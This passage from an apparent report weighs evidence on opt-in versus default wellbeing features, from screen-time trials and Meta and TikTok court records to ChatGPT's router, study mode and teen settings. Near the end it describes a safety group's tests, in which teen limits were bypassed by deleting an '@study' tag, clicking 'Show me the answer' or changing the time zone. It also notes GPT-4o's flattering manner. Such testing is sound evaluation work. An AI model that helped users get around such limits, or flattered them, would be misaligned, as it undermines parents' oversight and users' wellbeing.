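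A Danish trial with teenagers comes a little closer to that. For the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025), researchers spent two weeks recording how 269 people aged 13 to 17 used social media, then added one of three interruptions for four weeks. One group waited six seconds and saw how often they had opened the app that day. Another answered a question about their intentions or feelings. The third set a time goal and had to do a small task, such as turning the phone three times, to go beyond it.

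The teenagers' daily activity fell by 31–36%, and the heaviest users cut back most. Satisfaction with social media did not change, which suggests the teenagers gave up time they hadn't valued much. But every group received an interruption, so the teenagers' activity could be compared only with their own earlier use. Also, 61 of the 269 teenagers did not answer the final survey, and they may have been less satisfied than those who did.

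*Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* (Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues, 2026) reports a small randomised trial with 70 iPhone users. Half were given Wellspent, an app that shows a full-screen reminder after a period the user has chosen, and the other half served as a control group. Users can dismiss the reminder and carry on, much as they can with the break reminders in ChatGPT and Claude. Time on the participant's most problematic app fell by about 29 minutes a day. The main outcome, a questionnaire on problematic social media use, did not change significantly, and an earlier paper from the same trial found no overall effect on wellbeing.

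Stricter limits probably change behaviour more. *Before You Scroll Again* cites a systematic review in which strong lockouts outperformed notifications, although users often found the lockouts frustrating. Castelo, Kushlev and colleagues (2025), in *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones improves sustained attention*, found that blocking mobile internet completely improved mental health and wellbeing as well as attention. But people may abandon a tool if they can't relax its limits, and a limit they can override with a tap may hardly restrain them.

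A short delay before people can override a limit is a possible compromise, because a craving may pass in two minutes but a real need for the app will not. For this reason, Phone Dashboard had several versions with different delays. In their policy brief, Allcott and colleagues call the right amount of friction an open question and note that Apple's and Google's built-in tools mostly let people override a limit immediately. Anthropic's quiet hours also allow this, through a "Continue" button.

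Who sets the limit also seems to matter. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* describes four studies in which researchers asked young adults to limit their social media use, generally to 30 minutes a day. The first three involved 644 iPhone users under 30 and lasted three weeks, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). Most participants did not comply despite daily reminders, and those who cut back reported no greater improvement in wellbeing than those who carried on as usual. In the fourth study, 1.7% of participants kept to the limit every day and more than half did not meet it on any day, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Student Notebook*. The senior author, Andrea Howard, sees no reason to expect such a request to work on people who are not especially motivated to change.

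That result is a reason to doubt that switching on a demanding mode for everyone would work. Someone else had chosen the participants' target and no tool enforced it, so even with reminders they had to make all the effort themselves. The Danish teenagers didn't choose their interruptions either, but these took very little effort and came just as they opened the app. This fits the earlier evidence on defaults, in which people kept mild settings more readily than demanding ones.

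A badly chosen limit may increase use. *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, from the newsletter Techno Sapiens, describes experiments in which people who set a time limit for a five-minute task with sites such as Pinterest spent longer on the sites than people without a limit. Perhaps they treated the limit as an allowance to use up. Very low limits, of 10 to 40 seconds, did reduce the time spent. Herring (2025), in *Efforts to Reduce TikTok Screen Time Often Increase Usage*, reports University of Mississippi research suggesting that platforms' efforts to reduce screen time can lead certain users to spend longer online. A five-minute task is a poor guide to months of ordinary use, but a company that sets the first break reminder after three hours shouldn't assume that the reminder does no harm.

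### Why uptake is higher in studies than in ordinary use

The 89% uptake of limits in Phone Dashboard almost certainly wouldn't carry over to an opt-in wellbeing mode in an ordinary product. When Allcott and colleagues surveyed people at the start of the study, only 5% already used an app to limit their phone use. According to the policy brief, people rarely use the limits built into most major platforms and devices, including social media apps such as Instagram and TikTok, partly because companies bury them in settings menus.

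The participants were unusual in that they were willing to install a tracking app and answer surveys for three months. The recruitment ads reached 3.3 million people, of whom 26,101 clicked. Of the 18,589 who then qualified, fewer than half agreed to take part, and many of those dropped out or failed the researchers' checks before the treatments began. The ads did not mention phones or social media, so the study didn't attract only people who wanted to cut down.

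Participants also earned $25 for completing the later surveys and keeping Phone Dashboard installed until the end. This payment didn't depend on setting limits, but it gave them a reason to keep an app that ordinary users might delete once it annoyed them.

The guided setup probably mattered most. In a survey, participants stated how much time they would ideally spend on each app, then were told how to set limits and encouraged to enter the figures they had just given. Awareness in the coverage formula was therefore 100%, and the effort k in the present-bias model was close to zero. Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without this guidance.

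The baseline answers suggest that the guidance was strong. About 34% of participants had said they were "not at all" interested in limiting their apps, yet only 11% of those with the tool never set a binding limit, so roughly two-thirds or more of the uninterested people must have set one. Some may have found that they liked having limits, just as many people who were paid to try Bing found that they liked it. Others may simply have done what the survey suggested, which would fit with the finding that 42% would not give up any money to keep the tool.

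Research on other commitment devices gives more grounds for caution. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, offered 1,248 people contracts that would penalize them for skipping the gym. Many signed up and went more often, but their decisions partly reflected mistaken beliefs and random error in how they valued the contracts. Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept limits for weeks, and that those who set tighter limits showed more signs of self-control problems on other measures. This is a good answer for people who kept using the tool, but less so for those who set a loose limit once.

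One famous result no longer offers much support. In 2002, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch published experiments on people who set their own deadlines to overcome procrastination. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) repeated one of them and did not get the original result. Three weeks later, Ariely wrote in *An Update* (2026) that the 2002 paper's data contained serious anomalies, which the surviving records could not explain.

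*Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* (Peña-Albert, Ingram and colleagues, 2026) gives the best picture of ordinary use among these studies. It examined 472 unpaid participants who still opened Detox, an iPhone app that blocks other apps for a short time after too much continuous scrolling, every day. All had installed the app voluntarily, but 252 (53%) had turned off the blocking feature or set it too loosely to have much effect.

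The researchers showed 138 of these 252 people a prompt suggesting a one-minute block after every ten minutes of scrolling, and 46% accepted. Among those who accepted, the share whose scrolling triggered a block on a given day rose from 30% to 59% in the following week. After about a month, that share had fallen back to the level of the people who saw no prompt. The data don't show whether people had lost interest in the blocks or were scrolling less and so triggering fewer of them.

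A single question at the right moment can therefore get people to use a neglected setting again, at least for a few weeks. The people who accepted had given much the same answers about their screen-time goals and regrets as those who declined, but they had already chosen stricter settings and less often picked "Chill" as their goal for the day. If the same holds for AI assistants, asking users in a survey whether they want a wellbeing mode will do little to predict which of them would turn it on.

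## What company records show about wellbeing features on social media

In December 2021, Instagram launched Take a Break, a reminder that suggests a pause after users have scrolled for a length of time they chose. Users had to switch it on. In August 2026, the feature became a main subject of a federal trial in Oakland, California, where four states accused Instagram's owner, Meta, of designing its apps to hook teenagers and misleading the public about the dangers.

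A survey guided participants in the Phone Dashboard experiment through setting a limit, but teenagers on Instagram had to find the reminder and turn it on themselves. The court trial revealed how few of them used it and, according to a former employee, why Meta did not turn it on for them.

### How 1.8% and 90% can both be true

Only 1.8% of teenagers used Take a Break at one point, according to an internal document described in Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026). In a public blog post at the launch, however, Mosseri wrote that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminder in early tests kept it on. Meta published the post the day before he testified to Congress about social media's effects on young people, according to SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*.

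In the terms of the coverage formula, 90% is persistence and 1.8% is coverage. Dividing coverage by persistence gives the share of teenagers who ever switched the reminder on:

1.8% ÷ 90% = 2%

Out of 1,000 teenagers, about 20 turned the feature on and 18 kept it on. The blog post reported that 18 of those 20 kept it on, but left out the other 980. The two figures come from different dates, so the 2% is approximate. Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never disclosed the low figure and that parents had no way of knowing it.

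The 2% figure depends on how many teenagers knew about the reminder and what share of them turned it on, and the trial coverage gives neither number. If every teenager knew about it, only 2% of those who knew turned it on. If one in ten knew, a respectable 20% of them did. Mosseri testified that "Most teens didn't want it," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in landmark trial* (2026), but that conclusion needs evidence that most teens had heard of it.

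George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's mental wellbeing team in 2022 and 2023, gave jurors much lower numbers. The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default* reports his team's finding that under 0.165% of teenagers on Instagram had enabled the reminder and paused when it appeared. A later review put the figure at 0.2%. Different definitions may explain part of the gap with 1.8%, because a teenager who sets a reminder but ignores it could count as a user in one document and not in another.

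Novaknown's *Instagram’s Teen ‘Break’ Was Mostly a Reminder Nobody Turned On* (2026), a blog post that relies on an expert report for the plaintiffs, gives 0.18% for the first half of 2022. It also says Meta had lowered its target for that period from 0.6% to 0.25%. If those figures are right, the feature missed even the lower target, which is hard to reconcile with Volichenko's testimony that his team reached its goal.

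Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, replied that two in a thousand still meant hundreds of thousands of teenagers, and Volichenko agreed. Stekloff also established that the reminder would never appear for someone who opens the app many times a day for short visits, regardless of their total length. When he asked whether Meta's communication about the tool had been a sham, Volichenko said no, it was accurate, but the goal had not been ambitious enough.

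### Why Meta kept it opt-in

Volichenko's team argued that Instagram should turn the reminder on automatically for younger teenagers, because far more people use a feature when they have to opt out of it. Management refused, and Volichenko testified that "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable" (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). These metrics were how long and how often people use Meta's products, and Meta earns more from advertising when people stay longer.

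According to The Next Web, Volichenko also said employees feared that an opt-out safety feature would cause large declines in the company's numbers, which several levels of managers would then have to explain to their superiors. He testified that when he raised the low adoption figures, his manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect Meta against coming lawsuits.

Most of this comes from one former employee. The expert report that describes the same refusal relies on his deposition, so it is not independent confirmation. Other evidence supports part of his account. Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, acknowledged in court that the company knew fewer people would use Take a Break if it was off by default. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026), a study of the court documents for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, says Meta correctly predicted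 internally that 99% of teenagers would not use opt-in break features.

Quiet Mode, which silences late-night notifications, had a similar history. Instagram launched it in 2023 as an opt-in feature, and an internal document put adoption at 8.7%. Volichenko testified that leadership declined to turn it on by default for younger teenagers and that the setting was hard to find. Still, it reached almost five times as many teenagers as Take a Break. One possible reason is that Quiet Mode is less disruptive, since it works while users sleep, whereas a break reminder interrupts something they enjoy. A coach that challenges its user is more like the break reminder.

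Arturo Bejar, a former Meta engineering director, called Take a Break "designed to fail" because most people never change the setting and anyone who does can snooze the reminder. Turning the reminder on by default solves the first problem, but people can still snooze it.

### What happened after the default changed

Instagram turned on Take a Break by default for teenagers in September 2024, as part of a new set of protections called Teen Accounts. Mosseri told the court that this change made the low initial uptake "entirely moot". He said the feature had helped, though less than Meta had hoped. He added that it was one of many features, since no single one would solve the problem. A lawyer for Colorado replied that Meta had changed the default only after the states sued in 2023.

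Mosseri also said that usage had "significantly improved" since the early figures, but the reports of his testimony give no number. Far more teenagers must now see the reminder, since it is on by default. It would be more useful to know how many teenagers close the app when the reminder appears, compared with similar teenagers who don't see it. Without that comparison, nobody outside Meta can tell whether the change reduced time on the app as much as its managers had feared.

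The trial ended in a settlement on August 26, 2026, during its second week, before the jury reached a verdict. Meta denied liability. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) calculates from the settlement documents that Meta will pay the states between $12.2 billion and $17.2 billion over ten years. The higher sum depends on whether TikTok, Snap and YouTube take on similar obligations.

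The settlement also replaces several mild defaults with much stronger ones. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), teenagers get a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and a block between midnight and 6 am, and only a parent can lift either one. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes do not count toward the two hours.

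The deal also requires Meta, by late December 2026, to interrupt teenagers by default after 60 and 90 minutes of daily use, and to show them a notice after any 15 minutes of continuous use. Meta must also give an independent auditor data on how the interruptions perform, with separate results for teenagers who average at least 60 minutes a day and for those who average at least 90. If that data becomes public, it will be far more informative than the adoption figures from the trial.

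### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

In 2023, before Instagram changed its default, TikTok set a 60-minute daily limit on every account registered to someone under 18. When teenagers reach the limit, the app prompts them for a passcode to continue. Those aged 13 and over can enter the passcode without a parent's help and can change the limit in the settings.

Kentucky's attorney general sued TikTok in October 2024. The complaint alleges that in TikTok's own tests, the prompt reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107, a fall of 1.4%. It also alleges that TikTok judged the tool's success by whether media coverage improved public trust in the company, rather than by how much it reduced teenagers' use.

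TikTok also limited how much its screen-time tools could reduce use. Chapman and Steinberg quote an internal message, cited in the Kentucky complaint, in which the company's head of research and development accepts "a 5% drop in stay time" among minors and heavy users. Product teams then had to show that their tools stayed within these "guardrails", which also covered the share of users who came back. A 5% drop is about five minutes a day for a teenager who uses TikTok for 108.5 minutes, and about twelve minutes for the tenth of 13- to 17-year-olds who use it most, for more than four hours a day.

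Estimates of the size of the effect are inconsistent. According to an expert report for other plaintiffs, TikTok's screen-time tools reduced minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 on weekends in randomized tests. These reductions are several times the Kentucky figure and, for an average teenager, more than the 5% allowance. The two documents may describe different tools or groups of users, and we can't choose between their estimates without the underlying test reports. Even the larger reductions are well below the 22 minutes a day that adults saved with the limits they set in Phone Dashboard.

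TikTok's records are clearer about coverage. The same plaintiffs' expert tabulated the share of users who had each tool on between January 2024 and January 2025:

| TikTok feature | How it starts | Share of users with it on |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit reminder | On by default | 77–91% |
| Screen-time breaks | Off until switched on | 1.4–1.5% |
| Sleep reminders | Off until switched on | 0.7–1.8% |

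Under the formula from the meta-analysis of defaults, the gap between the daily limit and the breaks is equivalent to an effect size between 1.9 and 2.3. That is about three times the average of 0.68 in the published experiments. The comparison is rough because the two features differ in more than their defaults, but it supports the earlier suspicion that the gap between opt-in and opt-out is wider in an app than in an experiment.

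Low awareness explains only part of the low opt-in figures. According to an internal TikTok figure, 37% of users knew about its screen-time tools. If 1.5% of all users had breaks turned on, that is only about 4% of those who knew about the tools. Between 20% and 59% of users, depending on the expert report, had told TikTok they wanted more such tools. Either many of them didn't want this particular one or the setup put them off. One plaintiffs' expert counted seven steps to adjust the settings, the kind of small immediate effort that a present-biased user keeps postponing.

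Despite the high coverage, the total effect was small. If the Kentucky figure is right and about 85% of teenagers had the prompt on, it saved each of them less than two minutes a day on average (1.5 ÷ 0.85). An opt-in tool with 1.5% coverage would need to save each user 100 minutes a day to match that total. A provider could therefore turn on a wellbeing mode for nearly everyone and report high coverage, even if the mode had almost no effect.

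This was a particular danger for TikTok's prompt because it bothered people very little, which kept them from switching it off but also made it weak. TikTok's break videos had the same flaw. Internal research attributed their weakness to "very low friction", and an undated study found that 91% of users watched less than five seconds of a video. The Danish trial described earlier recorded falls of 31–36% with interruptions that were also easy to pass, but those appeared when teenagers opened the app. TikTok's prompt appears after an hour, when a teenager is already absorbed. Some of the difference must also come from the Danish trial's lack of a control group.

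If TikTok's result applies to Instagram, Meta's managers may have refused to turn on a reminder that would have made the company lose very little. They could also have limited the loss by making the reminder easy to dismiss.

### Teen Accounts and the 97% who stay

Meta's Teen Accounts, for users under 18, are private by default and start with the strictest controls on messages and sensitive content. Teenagers also see a dismissible notice after 60 minutes of use. In 2025, Meta said that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the restrictions on. WTOP's *Meta expands teen accounts to Facebook and Messenger* (2025) also reports this figure.

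This looks like near-universal acceptance, but users under 16 need a parent's permission to leave. A teenager goes uncounted among the leavers unless she wants to leave, asks a parent, and gets a yes. Suppose that 30% of teenagers want to leave, a third of those ask, and 30% of the parents who are asked agree:

30% × 1/3 × 30% = 3%

That would give Meta its 97% even though nearly a third of teenagers wanted the restrictions lifted. The real proportions could be quite different, and many teenagers may be content, but we can't tell from the 97%. A figure for 16- and 17-year-olds, who can change the settings themselves, would be much better evidence of whether teenagers accept the restrictions freely. The 97% also leaves out teenagers who told Instagram they were adults, since their accounts never had the restrictions.

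Parents often use wellbeing settings no more than their children do. Parental supervision, which lets a parent see and control some of a child's settings, reportedly covered under 10% of teenagers on Instagram at the end of 2022 and under 1% on Snapchat. Newer figures appear to be scarce. SBS reports that Mosseri could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of teen accounts with parental controls turned on.

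Few children get a protection that a parent has to set up, and few lose one that a parent has to turn off, in part because many parents never open the settings. For this reason, most families will probably keep the two-hour limit under the Oakland settlement, whatever they think of it.

Users also gain nothing from keeping a protection that doesn't work. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts Broken Promises* (2025) tested 47 of the 53 safety features that Meta listed and users could see. It rated 30 (64%) as ineffective or discontinued, nine as helpful but limited, and only eight as working as they should. In early tests, adults could still message teenagers despite the measures meant to stop them.

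Fairplay, which campaigns for stricter rules on children's technology, had a position before the tests began, and Meta disputes some of the findings. The testers sent abusive messages, including one encouraging the recipient to kill themselves, from one Teen Account to another, and a filter for offensive words let them through. According to Value the Markets' *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*, Meta replied that the filter was only ever meant to screen message requests, which come from people the user hasn't yet accepted. That may describe the design fairly, but a parent who reads that a filter is on would probably expect it to catch such a message. The tests mostly concern contact and content, so they don't show how well the 60-minute notice works.

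### How far to trust the records

Company records have two advantages over the experiments on defaults and screen-time limits. They cover very large numbers of ordinary users who hadn't volunteered for a study, and they show what companies do when a wellbeing feature threatens their income. The researchers had no revenue to protect, so their experiments could not have produced evidence like TikTok's 5% guardrail.

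Much of this is public only because of lawsuits. European law requires large platforms to publish yearly assessments of the risks they pose, and Chapman and Steinberg compared Meta's and TikTok's with the American court documents. TikTok's 2025 assessment states that 2,619,937 users in the European Union had filtered keywords or hashtags. Like Instagram's 90%, the figure is true but published without the number readers need to interpret it, so they can't tell whether it is a lot or whether the filters helped those users.

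However, litigants choose which documents the public sees. Chapman and Steinberg caution that the material released so far mostly supports the plaintiffs' arguments, and that the companies say they haven't yet had a full chance to present other evidence. Mosseri complained in court about lawyers "taking small bits from much larger documents". The settlement then ended the Oakland trial weeks early, before jurors heard Meta's full reply. Some documents may also have stayed hidden because, as Volichenko testified, Instagram staff routinely marked material as legally privileged if the company would not want the public to see it. Meta had not publicly responded to that allegation when The Next Web reported it.

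Many of the figures are undated, and some predate the current versions of the features. "Adoption" can mean that a setting is on, that a person switched it on, or that a person did what it suggested. These different definitions may explain much of the gap between the 0.165% and 1.8% figures for Take a Break. Most of the figures also have no control group. TikTok did run randomized tests, but outsiders know the results only from a few sentences in complaints and expert reports, and those accounts disagree.

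These figures also measure only settings and minutes, not wellbeing. A teenager who spends ten minutes less on TikTok may spend them asleep or on YouTube. The figures are most useful for predicting the coverage of an AI wellbeing mode. If a provider only puts an optional mode in a settings menu, a realistic starting guess is 1–2% coverage, about what the earlier invented example assumed for the coach. Coverage could be higher for a coach than for a break reminder if people seek out its advice, or lower if they find its challenges more annoying than a pop-up.

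## What usage figures show about modes in AI chatbots

The guess of 1–2% comes from social media, and AI companies rarely publish figures on who uses their optional modes. One exception dates from August 2025, when OpenAI began choosing for ChatGPT users when to use a reasoning model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then revealed how many people had used a reasoning model before and after the change. The change is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on the default for an AI mode.

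A reasoning model works through a problem step by step before it answers. This usually helps with hard questions, but the user may have to wait several minutes. Before GPT-5, people who wanted a reasoning model had to pick it from a menu. GPT-5 came with a router, a system that examined each question and sent it to either a fast, cheap model or a slower reasoning model.

Altman wrote that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to Plus, which costs $20 a month, it had risen from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) quoted Altman's post in a blog about programming and AI, and remarked on how few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o, then the standard model.

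### What the router figures measure

The router changed what users got when they didn't choose a model, so Altman's figures are evidence about defaults. OpenAI built the router to improve answers, and the figures cover only use, so they can't show effects on wellbeing. But a reasoning model resembles a coach in one way, because the user puts up with an annoying wait now to get something better later.

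The router was on for free users in general, so its coverage was close to 100%, not 7%, but on a given day it sent only a few of them to a reasoning model. Similarly, if a wellbeing mode took effect only when users asked for personal advice, many more people would have it on than would notice it.

The figure of under 1% may also understate how many people sometimes chose reasoning themselves. If 5% of free users used ChatGPT every day and picked a reasoning model one day a week, the daily share would be 5% ÷ 7, or about 0.7%. Someone with one hard question a week could be using the menu sensibly and still be missing from the count on the other six days.

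Several other things changed along with the default. Altman posted the figures within days of GPT-5's release, when many people were trying it out. OpenAI was also raising the limits on how often Plus subscribers could use reasoning. Those subscribers could still select it by hand, and the 24% combines their choices with the router's. Curiosity and higher limits could explain a good part of the rise among Plus users, but are a less convincing explanation for the sevenfold rise among free users, almost none of whom had selected a reasoning model before.

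Plus users chose reasoning at least seven times as often as free users when both had to ask for it. People who pay for an assistant probably bring it harder questions and know more about its settings. Uptake of an opt-in coach might therefore be much higher among subscribers than the 1–2% seen on social media, but no higher among other users.

### Why OpenAI switched the router off

The new default for free users lasted four months. According to the *ChatGPT release notes*, OpenAI ended automatic switching on December 11, 2025 for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI said this was "To maximize choice", but free users could already select Thinking and lost only the automatic switch.

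A source told WIRED that the GPT-5 router had reduced ChatGPT's number of daily users because reasoning models can take minutes to reply, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back once the technology improved. Reasoning models also cost more to run. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* argues that the company was betting that many people would never check which model they were using.

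These explanations are compatible, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered. The claim about daily use comes from one unnamed source, and nobody has published the size of the drop. If the claim is right, the coverage formula would miss the loss, because an impatient user could open ChatGPT less often without changing a setting.

Plus and Pro subscribers kept automatic switching until September 14, 2026, when OpenAI retired it for them too. The one exception is that ChatGPT can still switch models for safety purposes.

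In September 2025 the router was sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which OpenAI thought handled them better. The Decoder and Gizmodo describe the December rollback as the end of this protection, but according to OpenAI's notes the change came on October 3. The company updated its fast model that day, said it now handled such conversations just as well, and began sending them there so that people got help sooner. This routing, which affects few conversations, has outlasted the automatic switching that made ordinary users wait.

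OpenAI also changed how much reasoning people got without changing which mode they were in. In September 2025 it added a control for thinking time and made "Standard" the default for Plus users instead of the longer "Extended", after complaints about slow answers. In January 2026 it shortened Standard because it had observed that users prefer faster responses. It also shortened Extended by mistake, so for 25 days people who had chosen longer thinking got less of it while their setting stayed the same. A provider could weaken a coach in the same way, and the figures for uptake and persistence would not show it.

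Users do change some settings in large numbers. ChatGPT's Health feature, which people can connect to their medical records, could ask for permission each time it used their data or use the data without asking. More than 70% of Health users had chosen the second option, and OpenAI cited that share in September 2026 when it changed the starting setting for new connections. These users had already taken the trouble to connect their records, and each permission request reminded them that they could stop the requests. Stopping them also removed an annoyance, unlike turning on a coach, which adds one.

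### The removal and return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The older model was known for flattering people, and OpenAI had drawn criticism over one version that was close to sycophantic. Removing GPT-4o was therefore a rough test of what happens when a company takes an agreeable assistant away from people who are used to it.

Paying customers objected so strongly to the removal of GPT-4o that OpenAI reversed it within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026). Subscribers could choose GPT-4o again, while GPT-5 remained the default. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some Plus and Pro users had wanted more time to move creative work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth.

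By late January 2026, only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. OpenAI gave this as a reason to retire the model for good on February 13, and a second wave of protest followed. One complaint, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune, was that the newer model seemed cold by comparison.

Most users could not choose the agreeable model once it was no longer the default, so the 0.1% figure does not show that hardly anyone wanted it. Only paying subscribers could open the model menu, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If one user in twenty were a subscriber, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the option. That share is still small, about the same as the uptake of TikTok's opt-in features, but it does not prove that the other 98% preferred GPT-5. Even 0.1% could have been several hundred thousand people, since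 ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in September 2025.

OpenAI had also changed the replacement in the meantime. It says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it added presets such as "Friendly" and controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A small group of paying customers had in effect changed the assistant for everyone else. Some people may have stopped choosing GPT-4o because the default had become more like it.

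Even if very few people switch off an opt-out coach, the provider may soften it for everybody if those people are loyal and loud enough. The protest fits the earlier prediction that existing users will resent a new default more than newcomers will. It is an imperfect test, though, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many ways besides being less flattering, and OpenAI had given people no time to adjust.

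The default assistant can change within weeks. On January 22, 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant's personality more conversational, and on February 10 it made the model's tone "more measured and grounded". Users can choose a preset called "Candid" or turn the warmth down, but those who never opened the personalization menu got both changes by default.

### Study mode

Study mode is the ChatGPT feature most like a coach who withholds the easy answer. It gives hints, asks guiding questions and checks whether the student has understood. When OpenAI launched it in July 2025, students had to switch it on themselves. Since July 2026, parents with a linked account have been able to make it the default for new chats.

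OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) does not give the share of students who turn on the tutoring mode. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. Those uses could include asking for a finished essay, so the figure doesn't show how many would accept a tutor.

According to the same post, 18 million people a week use a related feature, interactive maths and science explanations. That is under 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users, who numbered more than a billion by September 2026. But most of those users are not students, and an interactive diagram is a pleasant extra that doesn't withhold anything from them. The figure therefore can't show whether uptake of study mode is high or low.

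OpenAI has also run randomized trials of study mode. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said the trials show gains in performance but declined to give numbers. Even with numbers, trials in which a teacher or researcher tells students to use a mode would provide little evidence about which students open it on their own for homework.

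### What starts on and what starts off for teenagers

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a bundle of settings for users aged 13 to 17. ChatGPT applies it automatically to anyone who gives an age under 18 or whom a prediction model estimates to be under 18, based on signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they are active. An adult wrongly classified as under 18 can leave the teen settings by proving their age through Persona, an outside verification company, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Teens*.

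This makes the bundle as a whole a default that a real teenager can't leave honestly. The individual settings inside it start in very different positions, which Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* lists:

| Setting | How it starts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Reduced sensitive content | On | A linked parent, but not the teenager |
| Homework reminders | On | The teenager can ignore them |
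| Study mode for every new chat | Off | The teenager or a linked parent |
| Study hours (study mode at set times) | Off, with no hours set | The teenager or a linked parent |
| Quiet hours (no ChatGPT at set times) | Off, with no hours set | The teenager or a linked parent |
| Use of chats to train future models | On | The teenager or a linked parent |

Only the content filter is a locked default. The features meant to get teenagers to work harder or take a break from ChatGPT are all reminders or opt-in settings. Most teenagers will have an ordinary assistant with a stricter filter and some suggestions, but a headline about automatic enrolment could easily lead parents to think their children now have a tutor.

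A parent who wants study hours has to link accounts, get the teenager to accept, find the setting and choose the times. Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, note that OpenAI had not disclosed the number of linked accounts at launch. They add that parental controls fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them. If linking were as rare as parental supervision on Instagram, at under 10%, and half of the linked parents set study hours, fewer than 5% of teenagers would have them. Teenagers can also set study hours for themselves, but they have to take the initiative, as they did with study mode.

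### Testing the teen mode

Torney and Radesky wrote for Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates technology for families. Its Youth AI Safety Institute ran about 2,000 prompts through ChatGPT in the weeks before the launch and about 2,000 more afterward, mostly on accounts with a stated age between 13 and 17. The institute published the results in October in *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

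The testers checked the learning features by attaching a geometry problem set or a history writing task and asking ChatGPT to complete it, 40 times on a 13-year-old's account and 40 times on a 17-year-old's. Even in study mode, ChatGPT often displayed a pop-up with options for how to proceed, including a "Show me the answer" button. The pop-up appeared in 43% of responses on the 13-year-old's account, which had study hours on, and in 90% on the 17-year-old's.

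A second way around study hours is to delete the "@study" tag that ChatGPT adds to a teenager's messages during the hours a parent has set. Deleting it once in a chat brings back the ordinary assistant, which completed every assignment in the tests. With study mode off, ChatGPT showed the new homework reminder in 91% of the 80 runs but did the homework in all of them, up from about 80% of runs before the launch.

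OpenAI told Axios that the exit from study hours is deliberate. Fried (2026) reports in *Not safe for kids* that the company consulted education experts and teenagers and chose a flexible design over a hard parental lock. OpenAI and the institute agree on the facts but disagree about what a parent's setting should do. The institute calls study hours "a default, not a lock", and OpenAI's help page accurately describes them as a setting for how new chats start.

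The test shows that study mode is easy to leave, but it didn't measure how many teenagers leave it. The testers were told to get the homework done, so they took every exit they found. Some real students will let study mode guide them, especially before an exam, when a finished worksheet won't help. Still, the design makes leaving more likely than an ordinary default would. Unlike the people who forgot to switch back from Bing, a student who sees "Show me the answer" on assignment after assignment has to turn it down each time, often close to a deadline.

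Quiet hours were harder to bypass. Teenagers could not open a chat during those hours unless they changed the time zone on their device. The institute found that teenagers can also unlink their account from a parent's at any time, so even this limit depends partly on their consent.

Break reminders hardly ever appeared. A teenager should see one after using ChatGPT for 90 minutes within three hours, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026). The testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single conversation of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over several chats, so the reminders seem to track the length of one conversation rather than total time on ChatGPT. Instagram's reminder had a similar gap for people who made many short visits.

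The institute also compared how ChatGPT answered questions about mental health before and after the launch. Three psychiatrists had judged in advance that 201 of the prompts called for a referral to a crisis line, a professional or another medical resource. The share of those prompts that got a referral fell from 77% to 74%, and the share that got a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The largest change was in the share of replies that asked the user a question, such as whether they felt faint right now, which fell from nearly all to 13%.

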